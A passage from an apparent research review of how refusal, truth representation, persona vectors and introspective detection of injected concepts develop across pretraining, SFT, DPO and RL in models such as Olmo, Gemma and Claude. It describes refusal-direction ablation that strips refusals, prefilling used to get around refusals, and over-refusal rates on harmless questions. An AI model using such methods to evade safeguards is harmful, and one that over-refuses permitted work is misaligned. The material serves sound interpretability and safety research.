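Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tracked a different kind of recognition through Olmo 3's training: telling true statements from false ones. They made pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always true of somebody else, so a probe can't succeed by spotting unlikely words. For each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe on the last token's activation at one layer, using up to a million labelled statements, and tested it on 36,000 others.

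The measure is probe error, $E = 1 - \text{AUC}$, which is 0.5 at chance and 0 for a perfect ranking. The table shows the results with a million labels.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of main pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of mid-training | 0.105 | not tested |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
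| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Less than 1% of the way through main pretraining, a probe on the 7B model already ranked a false and a true statement correctly about 71% of the time. The fall during mid-training is large for a stage with only 100 billion tokens. Because the mid-training text includes material resembling post-training data, it is unclear how much Olmo 3 would have improved if trained on ordinary web pages instead.

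Post-training lowered the error further. With a million labels, the gain was complete after SFT, and the SFT, DPO and final models differed by no more than 0.002. With only 1,000 labels, post-training helped much more, lowering the 7B error from 0.21 in the base model to 0.16 after SFT and 0.14 after DPO. At 32B, DPO did not lower it further. A probe trained on enough examples does almost as well on the base model, so post-training seems mainly to make the distinction easier to find.

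The fall in error during pretraining combines learning facts with learning to represent truth. A model that has never read about Bruce Darnell can't represent the claim about him as false, so the error will fall as the model learns more facts, even if its representation of truth stays the same. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) separates the two in a small model trained for the purpose. The model memorised its facts first, and a linear representation of truth appeared abruptly much later, after about 7,500 batches. Testing Olmo 3 only on facts that a checkpoint can already recall would show whether large models follow the same order.

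A model's behaviour may also fluctuate between checkpoints even when its probe results change smoothly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus, an open multilingual model, alternate between truth and "truthiness" when prompted. An Olmo 3 32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised consistently better than one at 4.9 trillion. Further training can apparently make a model worse at using what it represents, and a study with only a few checkpoints could easily miss this.

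### Dating a feature's effect on the output

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) identify when a feature starts to influence the model's output. They train one crosscoder on three checkpoints from the same run, which gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. They choose checkpoints from around the points where task accuracy or the model's activations change sharply.

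Their tests cover subject-verb agreement, where one next word is grammatical and another is not. For a sentence opening $x$, they compute

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong word} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct word} \mid x)$$

A latent's indirect effect, $\text{IE}$, is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the latent was helping the model choose the correct word. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint $c$ is that checkpoint's share of the total:

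$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_k |\text{IE}_k|}$$

If removing a latent raises $m$ by 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the second and 0.6 at the third, its three shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Most of its influence is therefore at the last checkpoint.

In Pythia 1B, accuracy on this task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. The latents kept changing long after that, as more abstract ones replaced simple word detectors. One that responds to the word fragment "ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Another, which responds to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 at the same points.

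Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects in this measure from gradients, and they acknowledge that such estimates do not guarantee causation. The measure also uses absolute values, so it treats a latent that harms performance like one that helps. And the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues found in L1 crosscoders could make a latent look newer than it is.

The study covers only grammar, so it doesn't show when any internal check forms, though its method could be used to find out. To apply it to refusal, researchers could replace the two words with the openings of a refusal and a compliant answer, and include harmless requests as a control. If a latent had responded to harmful requests since early pretraining but affected the answer only after SFT, that would support the second account of origin for that part of the check.

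### Character traits across pretraining

Pretraining also teaches a model to write in ways that a check might later have to prevent. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits, at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to act evil, so the researchers described a character called Alex who wants to cause harm and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do. They did the same with a harmless Alex. They then used another model to filter out continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended trait. The vector is the difference between the mean activations on the two remaining sets of continuations.

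The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different rates. The effect of steering with the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished Instruct model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Results for Apertus were broadly similar, but its evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version.

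Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these traits originate in pretraining and that developers should intervene at that stage. Their evidence for an early origin is strong, at least in Olmo 3, but they did not test whether changing the pretraining data would work better than later training. An evil vector makes harmful text more likely, so it is not a check, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to recognise harm in a request.

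The model's resistance to evil and sycophantic answers seems to come mainly from preference training with DPO. After SFT, the vectors for these two traits pushed the model towards such answers at least as effectively as before, and only the impolite vector lost strength. DPO then reduced the influence of the evil and sycophantic vectors, whose directions had existed since early pretraining, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

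## Refusal compared across post-training stages and methods

Olmo 3's resistance to evil and sycophantic answers came mainly from DPO. In its predecessor, Olmo 2, refusal of harmful requests appeared one stage earlier, during SFT. The Olmo 2 result comes from *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, in which Andrey Labunets compared the base version of Olmo 2 1B with released checkpoints taken after SFT, after DPO and at two points during reinforcement learning.

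### Refusal along the Olmo 2 series

Labunets gave every checkpoint 60 harmful requests from AdvBench and used a classifier to count the refusals. Labunets then ablated each checkpoint's own refusal direction and counted the refusals again.

The base model hardly refused, and ablating the refusal direction changed almost nothing. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every request, and their refusal directions were nearly the same. Ablation lowered the refusal rate in all four, but by much less after SFT than after DPO or reinforcement learning. The later stages therefore seem to have kept the direction that SFT produced and made refusals depend on it more. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, because a refusal rate near 100% doesn't show how strongly a model prefers to refuse. If the SFT checkpoint had a stronger preference, more of its refusals would remain after the same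 ablation.

Du and colleagues found a similar contrast between the SFT-only and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When they ablated the SFT model's refusal direction in the Instruct model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 36%. Adding it made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The direction carried over surprisingly well for two models trained separately. Both teams' training may have attached refusal to something in the shared base model, or the teams may just have used similarly worded refusals.

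The later stages can change the model noticeably even when the refusal direction stays stable. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed Tülu 3.1, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B, through the same three kinds of training. Its activations spread over more dimensions during SFT and DPO, then over fewer during reinforcement learning.

### What a released series cannot separate

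Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so the Olmo 2 series shows only what DPO did to one SFT checkpoint with one dataset. The checkpoints also differ in how many updates they received. For these reasons, Labunets calls the comparison descriptive.

A jump at SFT is weak evidence that SFT built the mechanism behind a behaviour, because SFT also teaches a model to answer questions in the expected way, so many tests that require an answer will change most at that stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether Olmo 2 7B could recall information from its context, a task unrelated to safety. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 and 48 after the next two stages.

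The name of a training stage can be misleading. For example, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Olmo 3's Instruct models first go through the SFT designed for its reasoning models, then a second round of SFT on different data.

Researchers can better separate the effects of each stage by training several models with the stages in different orders. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. The study concerns value preferences, but the same design would show whether DPO increases a model's dependence on the refusal direction regardless of what comes before it.

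The training data may matter as much as the method. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), DPO on preferences for helpful answers removed some of the refusal that SFT had installed. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that unintended habits Tülu 3 models picked up during SFT sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in later stages, and it found no simple way to predict which.

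### How repeated openings could produce one direction

Labunets proposes that refusal ends up concentrated in a single direction because refusals in training data often start with the same word. Suppose the first token of the example refusal is $r$. SFT penalises the model by $-\log p(r)$ at that position. The gradient of this penalty with respect to the last-layer activation $h$ is

$$g = W(p - e_r) = -w_r + Wp$$

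Here $p$ is the model's list of next-token probabilities, and $e_r$ is a list with 1 for token $r$ and 0 for all others. The columns of $W$ are the tokens' output vectors, and $w_r$ is the vector for $r$. A step that reduces the penalty moves $h$ against the gradient, towards $w_r$ and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful request in the training data pushes the activation towards the same vector.

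To measure how concentrated these pushes are, Labunets uses the stable rank of a matrix:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of all the squared entries, and the denominator is the share of that sum along the matrix's single strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line and grows as they spread out. For $N$ refusals, let $E_r$ be the matrix whose rows are the lists $e_r$, and let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that start with token $k$. Then

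$$\text{sr}(E_r) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

If 80 refusals all share one opening, the stable rank is $80/80 = 1$. If they are spread evenly over 16 openings, each opening occurs five times and the stable rank is $80/5 = 16$. Having more openings raises the stable rank very little when one opening dominates. If 65 of the 80 refusals begin with "I" and 15 other openings occur once each, the stable rank is $80/65$, or about 1.2.

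This formula describes the training targets, but their effect on the model is less direct because the gradient also depends on $p$ and $W$, and training changes the activations only by changing the weights. When Labunets varied the openings without training the model, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose but soon levelled off. The stable rank roughly doubled between layer 15 and layer 7, one of the layers where the refusal direction has the most effect.

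Labunets also took one tiny training step on each of 60 requests and recorded how the activations moved. Steps that made a refusal's first word more likely moved the activations along the refusal direction. Steps towards a compliant answer, or towards random English words, moved them the opposite way. The movements for refusals were concentrated in a few directions, with stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3.

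These measurements come from the finished Instruct model, which already uses this direction to refuse. Moving along it is probably the easiest way to make a refusal more likely, regardless of how the direction arose. A better test of its origin would be to start from the base checkpoint and track the activations through an actual SFT run.

The explanation also covers only the action part of the check. Repeated openings could explain why harmful requests all push the model the same way, but the model still needs a signal that separates them from harmless ones. It could learn that signal during SFT or reuse one from pretraining.

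### Fine-tuning on one opening or sixteen

To test the effect of varied openings, Labunets taught Olmo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Labunets trained separate copies on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used about equally often. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions, because a model that refuses more often can also lose more refusals.

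Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank in their activations, and ablating a single direction was less effective on them. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. Ablation reduced refusals by at most 55 percentage points in the copy with 8 openings and 37.5 in the copy with 16. In both copies, this reduction was largest when the model first reached its highest refusal rate and shrank with further training, so the effect of ablation depends on the length of training as well as the variety of openings.

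This is better evidence than the single training steps, because Labunets controlled the openings and trained the models on them. But every copy started from a model that already had a refusal direction, and the new refusals may have partly reused it. The questions were harmless, so the models learned to refuse a topic rather than to recognise harm. The test ablated only one direction, so it doesn't show that varied openings make refusal more robust in general. Labunets doubts that they would be a complete defence. We don't yet know whether the result holds for larger models or for ordinary SFT, where refusals are a small part of a large training mixture.

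The derivation applies to SFT on the first word of an answer. It doesn't explain why the Olmo 2 checkpoints came to depend more on the direction after SFT, because DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives.

### Three methods applied to the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training methods without relying on a released series. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, and trained each one separately with three methods. The first was ordinary SFT. The second was SFT on answers that begin by reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. In outline, its loss is

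$$-\log p(y_c \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and the odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The first term is the SFT loss. The second falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

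The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and how often it refused 250 harmless XSTest questions that sound harmful.

| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: harmful answers | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
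| SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with safety reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

In Llama, SFT cut harmful answers by 8 points but raised refusals of harmless questions by 54 points. It seems to have taught the model to respond to alarming words more than to harm. ORPO led to the fewest harmful answers in every model, and to fewer refusals of harmless questions than SFT. Safety reasoning barely increased Gemma's refusals of harmless questions, but Gemma still gave many harmful answers to disguised requests.

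Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method and say they held the data fixed. However, they held fixed only the prompts for the two kinds of SFT, which included 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they built a different set of 11,179 examples for it from BeaverTails. ORPO's greater effect on harmful answers could come from that data.

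### What changed inside the models

SFT, ORPO and safety reasoning all moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the safety reasoning direction. That similarity is not very surprising, because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss.

In the models trained on safety reasoning, refusal may also be determined at a different point. The Gemma and Qwen versions write out their reasoning before they answer, so activations at the end of the prompt may come before refusal is determined. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama version often refused direct requests without writing any reasoning and its direction was still distinct.

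To find the parts of the network that produce refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. While the model reads a harmful request, they replace the activation of one component with its activation on a harmless request. They then measure how far the model's preference for a refusal word over a compliant one moves:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{harmful}}{\text{harmless} - \text{harmful}}$$

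An effect of 1 means the replacement did as much as changing the whole request. A negative effect means the component normally suppresses refusal.

In Llama, one attention head suppressed refusal under all three methods, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after safety reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After safety reasoning, Llama's refusals came mostly from a single multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the last few layers, with an effect of 0.90. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal over many components with similar effects, while safety reasoning spread it unevenly. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. The base model therefore shaped the refusal mechanism at least as much as the training method did.

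Some of these details are unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new ranking of Gemma's components correlated with the original at an average of only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after safety reasoning. They also used the same random seed throughout, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ.

Copying weights between models is another way to find what safety training changed. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some of the weights from a safety-trained version of a DeepSeek reasoning model into the original. They tested 30 harmful AdvBench requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. Copying the MLP weights made the original model refuse 27 of them, and copying the attention weights made it refuse 10. A second pair of models showed a similar pattern. The MLPs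 in these models have several times as many weights as the attention layers, which could explain some of the difference.

The MLP weights also made the DeepSeek model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the attention weights made it refuse none. Correct and mistaken refusals apparently depend on many of the same weights.

Preference training can affect models very differently. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models to decline questions that an image gives too little evidence to answer. This behavior is closer to the unknown-fact check than to refusing harmful requests. After DPO, two InternVL3 models declined 31% and 40% of such questions, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B declined 89%. After SFT or ORPO, all three models declined 84% to 95%.

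### Three properties that no method combined

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a good refusal mechanism should not depend on a few components, that strengthening it should not damage the model's other abilities, and that developers should be able to correct it with small, local changes. They call the problem a "trilemma" because none of their methods achieved all three.

They tested the second property by steering each model towards refusal and giving it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemma's accuracy stayed about the same. At the strongest setting, steering the SFT version of Qwen at the layers where harmful and harmless requests differed most cut its accuracy from 59% to 30%, though it also cut harmful answers from 33% to 6%. Llama's accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, but its three versions had scored only 28.5% to 35.5% before steering, and guessing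 among four options gives 25%. Llama is therefore a poor test of whether refusal can be separated from knowledge.

Local correction had limited success. Steering whole layers of the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal lowered its refusals of harmless questions from 31.6% to 20.4%, with little increase in harmful answers. Steering one attention head did not help, as one might expect when many components contribute about equally. Safety reasoning made Gemma easier to correct but also made its answers longer.

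Three methods failed to combine the properties in three models of similar size. "Trilemma" seems too strong a word for these results, because they don't show that the properties conflict.

### Why Olmo's base model hardly refuses and others do

Kissane and colleagues found that base models refused about half of harmful requests, while Olmo 2 1B hardly refused any. Size can't fully explain the difference, because one of the models Kissane and colleagues tested had only half a billion parameters. Training data probably matters, but nobody has measured how many refusals each model's data contained. The choice of requests may matter too, since Du and colleagues used different requests from Yu and colleagues and measured very different refusal rates in closely related Llama base models.

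Prompt format and scoring could also explain some of the gap. Base Gemma's answers depended heavily on the conversation format. Kissane and colleagues counted any answer that opened with a stock refusal phrase as a refusal, even if it went on to comply, while Labunets used a classifier that judges the whole response. Nguyen and colleagues point out that phrase matching can also miss refusals, because base models don't reliably use the stock phrases.

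The ablation test has a more basic problem for Olmo, because ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't make. Adding the direction would be more informative. In base Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the direction that Du and colleagues found barely reduced refusals, but adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. A base model can evidently contain a direction that produces refusals when added, even if the model's ordinary refusals hardly depend on it. Labunets accepts that the Olmo result doesn't rule out other refusal mechanisms in the base model.

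Olmo 2 seems to recognise harmful requests before it learns to refuse them, since the classifier that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained already worked on the 7B base model. In the 1B model, refusal appeared after SFT. Together, these results fit the second account of origin, in which post-training connects existing recognition to action. They come from models of different sizes, so running both tests on the same checkpoints would make the case much stronger.

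### The missing evidence on RLHF

Almost none of this evidence concerns RLHF with a learned reward model, although that method first made assistants like ChatGPT practical. The open checkpoint series that researchers use come from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model, but 14 came from the stage with checkable rewards and none from RLHF.

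Results for DPO may not carry over to RLHF. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) notes that in DPO the model generates nothing during training, which limits how far it can explore beyond the answers in the dataset. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them, so training can penalise a harmful answer, or reward the model for stopping halfway through one, even if no such answer appears in the preference data. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also trains on the model's own answers, but a reward for a correct calculation gives no direct feedback about refusing.

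Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that generate new answers during training, because the changing data would have made their comparison less controlled. Google used one such method, RLHF, on Gemma 2's chat models, which might help explain why their refusal direction differs so much from the base model's. But Google released no checkpoints from between the stages, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the difference came from RLHF or from the SFT before it.

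Researchers could compare RLHF and DPO by applying each separately to the same SFT checkpoint, using the same preference pairs to train the RLHF reward model and to run DPO. Testing both models on harmful and harmless requests would show whether RLHF helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones better or only changes how often it refuses.

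## Noticing an unintended output or a disturbed state: an ability traced to preference training

The effect of preference training on refusal is hard to separate from that of the SFT before it. The evidence is clearer for a model's ability to notice a disturbance in its own state, because researchers have trained copies of a single SFT checkpoint, some with a contrast between better and worse answers and others without it.

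### Injecting a concept into Claude

Lindsey (2026) developed the standard test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations on requests about other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and answered, and on control trials added nothing.

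An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has started writing about bread could infer from its own text that the concept had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false positive in 100 control trials. Some failures were odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

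The base models that Lindsey tested reported injections fairly often on control trials, and none did better than chance. Something in Claude's post-training therefore made accurate reports possible, but the comparison doesn't show which stage did.

### Asking whether the model meant a word

Injected concepts don't occur in ordinary use, but another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a check on the model's own output. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in Claude's answer with a random word. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or if it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

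Claude could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since "bread" is a strange response to an unrelated sentence. Lindsey tested whether it also used its earlier activations by adding the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the word appeared in the answer. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own more often and invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the word appeared had no such effect, so the model's judgment depended partly on what its activations represented before the answer.

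This resembles a check of output against intention. Before a model writes a word, its activations carry information about which word it is likely to write, and it can later compare that information with the word that appeared. Lindsey notes that tracking how likely each word was helps a model predict ordinary text too, so pretraining could produce part of the mechanism. Post-training could then strengthen it, because users sometimes write part of an assistant's response themselves to get around its refusals.

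*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to think of a food and describe it, the model largely settles on one before it writes anything. The experimenters began its answer with a different food, haggis, and asked the model whether it had written that opening. Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had written the opening.

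They then replaced the information stored at the user's tokens with information from a request specifically about haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite replacement could make the model disown an answer it had written itself. This works even if they make the replacement after the answer is complete, so the model seems to compare the answer with its stored intention only when giving a verdict.

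In Opus 4.1, injections affected this judgement most at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the best layer for detecting injected thoughts was about two thirds of the way through. The two abilities probably use different mechanisms, so knowing which training stage produced one doesn't tell us which stage produced the other.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could recognise inserted text, without changing any activations. The insertions contradicted a model's stable preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of them, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing its own text.

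In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either recognised the inserted text as foreign and followed it anyway, or returned to its usual preference without recognising the text. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model recognised the text, while a contrary preference mainly affected whether it changed course. In more realistic transcripts, hidden formatting tags also influenced some models' verdicts. A model can therefore recognise inserted text from surface cues, without relying on any earlier intention.

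### Detection first appears after DPO

The main evidence about training stages comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which tested base Gemma 3 27B and every released training stage of Olmo 3.1 32B. Base Gemma reported injections about as often when there was none as when there was one. Olmo's base and SFT models often reported injections on control trials and could not tell those trials from ones with a real injection. After DPO, false positives fell to almost zero and the model detected some of the real injections.

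To test whether DPO itself made the difference, the researchers ran their own training experiments. Most started from the Olmo SFT checkpoint and used the same 5,000 preference pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives each model's discrimination.

| Training | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|
| None (released SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
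| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |

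The shuffled version used the same answers and loss as standard DPO but randomly chose which answer to label as better. SFT on the preferred answers used good examples without any contrast. Neither produced detection, so detection required both a contrast and correct preference labels. It did not require SFT first, since DPO also worked on the base model.

The subject matter of the pairs made little difference. Training without any one of the eight kinds of data, such as safety, code or mathematics, still gave 8.3 to 14.2 points. Training on a single kind gave between 3.8 points, for safety, and 14.9, for multilingual data. The model therefore probably did not learn to detect injections from a few examples about refusing or about an AI's inner life.

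A model that usually answers "yes" can score below zero because injections can make some of its answers incoherent, and the scoring counts an incoherent answer as not reporting an injection. Such a model could rise to about zero just by losing the habit of saying "yes". So only the 14.4 points above zero, not the whole 26-point rise from the SFT checkpoint, are evidence that DPO produces detection.

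The effect also depends on $\beta$, the constant in the DPO loss that controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. In Olmo, where standard DPO used 0.1, a value of 0.01 gave 5.8 points and 0.5 gave −0.3. On base Gemma, the best of three settings gave only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's chat model. DPO on a few thousand pairs can start to produce the ability, but most of the chat model's ability must come from something else in Google's training or from much more training of the same kind.

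SFT can teach other kinds of self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to answer questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at predicting that it would give those answers, although the training examples never asked for such predictions.

### Recognising its own text begins at SFT

A less explicit kind of self-recognition appears one stage before injection detection. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain Olmo 3 32B was about each next token while reading its own text and text by other models. Their measure is entropy:

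$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and rises as it spreads probability over more tokens.

The base model was about equally uncertain on its own text and on other text. After SFT, the model was more certain on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning widened the gap.

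Part of this effect seems to come from pretraining. Suppose the model reads a token with surprise $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave that token. If its entropy changes from $H$ to $H'$, the relative change is roughly

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + b$$

The average surprise of a token sampled from the model's own predictions is $H$, so the fraction on the right measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. The coefficient $a$ was similar in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B, so the base model already becomes less certain after an unexpected token. The constant $b$ was strongly negative only in the chat format, where the model becomes more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

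The model does not use this signal when it reports that someone else began its answer. When the experimenters replaced only the part of the stored information related to surprise and entropy, the model's report did not change. Replacing everything else reproduced the full effect. A model can thus use one signal to respond to unfamiliar text and another to report it, and the two abilities may come from different stages of training.

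### The circuit of carriers and gates

To find out how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined each layer after the injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from trials without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer.

They then broke the MLPs down into features and scored how strongly each one favoured "Yes" over "No":

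$$\text{score}_j = f_j \; d_j \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's activation, $d_j$ is the direction it writes to the model's activations, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the output vectors for the two words. The 200 features with the most negative scores are the candidate "gates". Many are active around negative answers to all sorts of questions, so they seem to make the model answer "no" by default generally.

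An injection weakens the gates. The most important gate is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active as the injected vector gets stronger in either direction. Features called "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection, weaken it. Each carrier responds to certain directions. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite". Removing a few of the hundreds of thousands of carriers has little effect, but blocking all of them roughly doubled the gate's activation.

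If the carriers weaken the gates enough, the model stops giving its default "no" and reports an injection. When the researchers set the gates back to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave an undisturbed model the gate values from injection trials, it reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore have a causal effect on the report, though they don't account for all of it.

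Like the unknown-fact check in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this circuit has a negative answer as its default, which specific evidence switches off.

The gate's response to injections is much weaker in base Gemma, which suggests that post-training developed this part of the circuit. But the researchers identified the gate in the chat model and, as with crosscoders, a base model could do something similar with features that don't match the chat model's. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the training experiments.

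Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a different circuit in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They asked three smaller chat models which of ten tokens, if any, had received an injection. A group of 32 attention heads affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, no single attention head seemed important. The two accounts may be compatible, because the tasks differ and Zou and colleagues selected their 32 heads as a group. In both accounts, separate parts of the model determine whether it reports something and what it reports.

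### Refusal training hides some detections

Chat models often say that they have no thoughts or feelings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether this habit also makes them deny real injections. At a moderate injection strength, ablating the refusal direction in Gemma's chat model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points.

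The researchers repeated the test on four other models. At the best setting for each of the five, discrimination rose by 14.6 points (Olmo 3.1) to 58.2 points (Gemma). Ablating a random direction generally had no such benefit. The gate in Gemma still responded to injections after the ablation, so the circuit does not depend on the refusal direction. Refusal seems to stop models from reporting some of the injections they detect. Ablating the refusal direction is useful for measuring this hidden detection, but it would be a bad way to improve detection in practice because it also makes models comply with harmful requests.

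A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned chat models with DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed internal states and the rejected answer denied them. Detection rose in most models while false positives stayed near zero. The improvement came from learning not to deny internal states rather than from learning to sound introspective. Pairs that preferred emotional language caused many false positives, and pairs that preferred hesitant language had no effect.

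Lindsey found a similar but less consistent effect in Claude. Anthropic had trained variants of its models to avoid refusals, and some of them detected injections better than the released versions. Others often reported injections that had not happened. A tendency to report injections is evidently useful only if the model also has a reliable signal to base its reports on.

### A new ability or a new default

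Preference training might only have taught the model to say "no" by default. An accurate detector needs such a default, so base Gemma might have the same signal as the chat model but answer "yes" too often.

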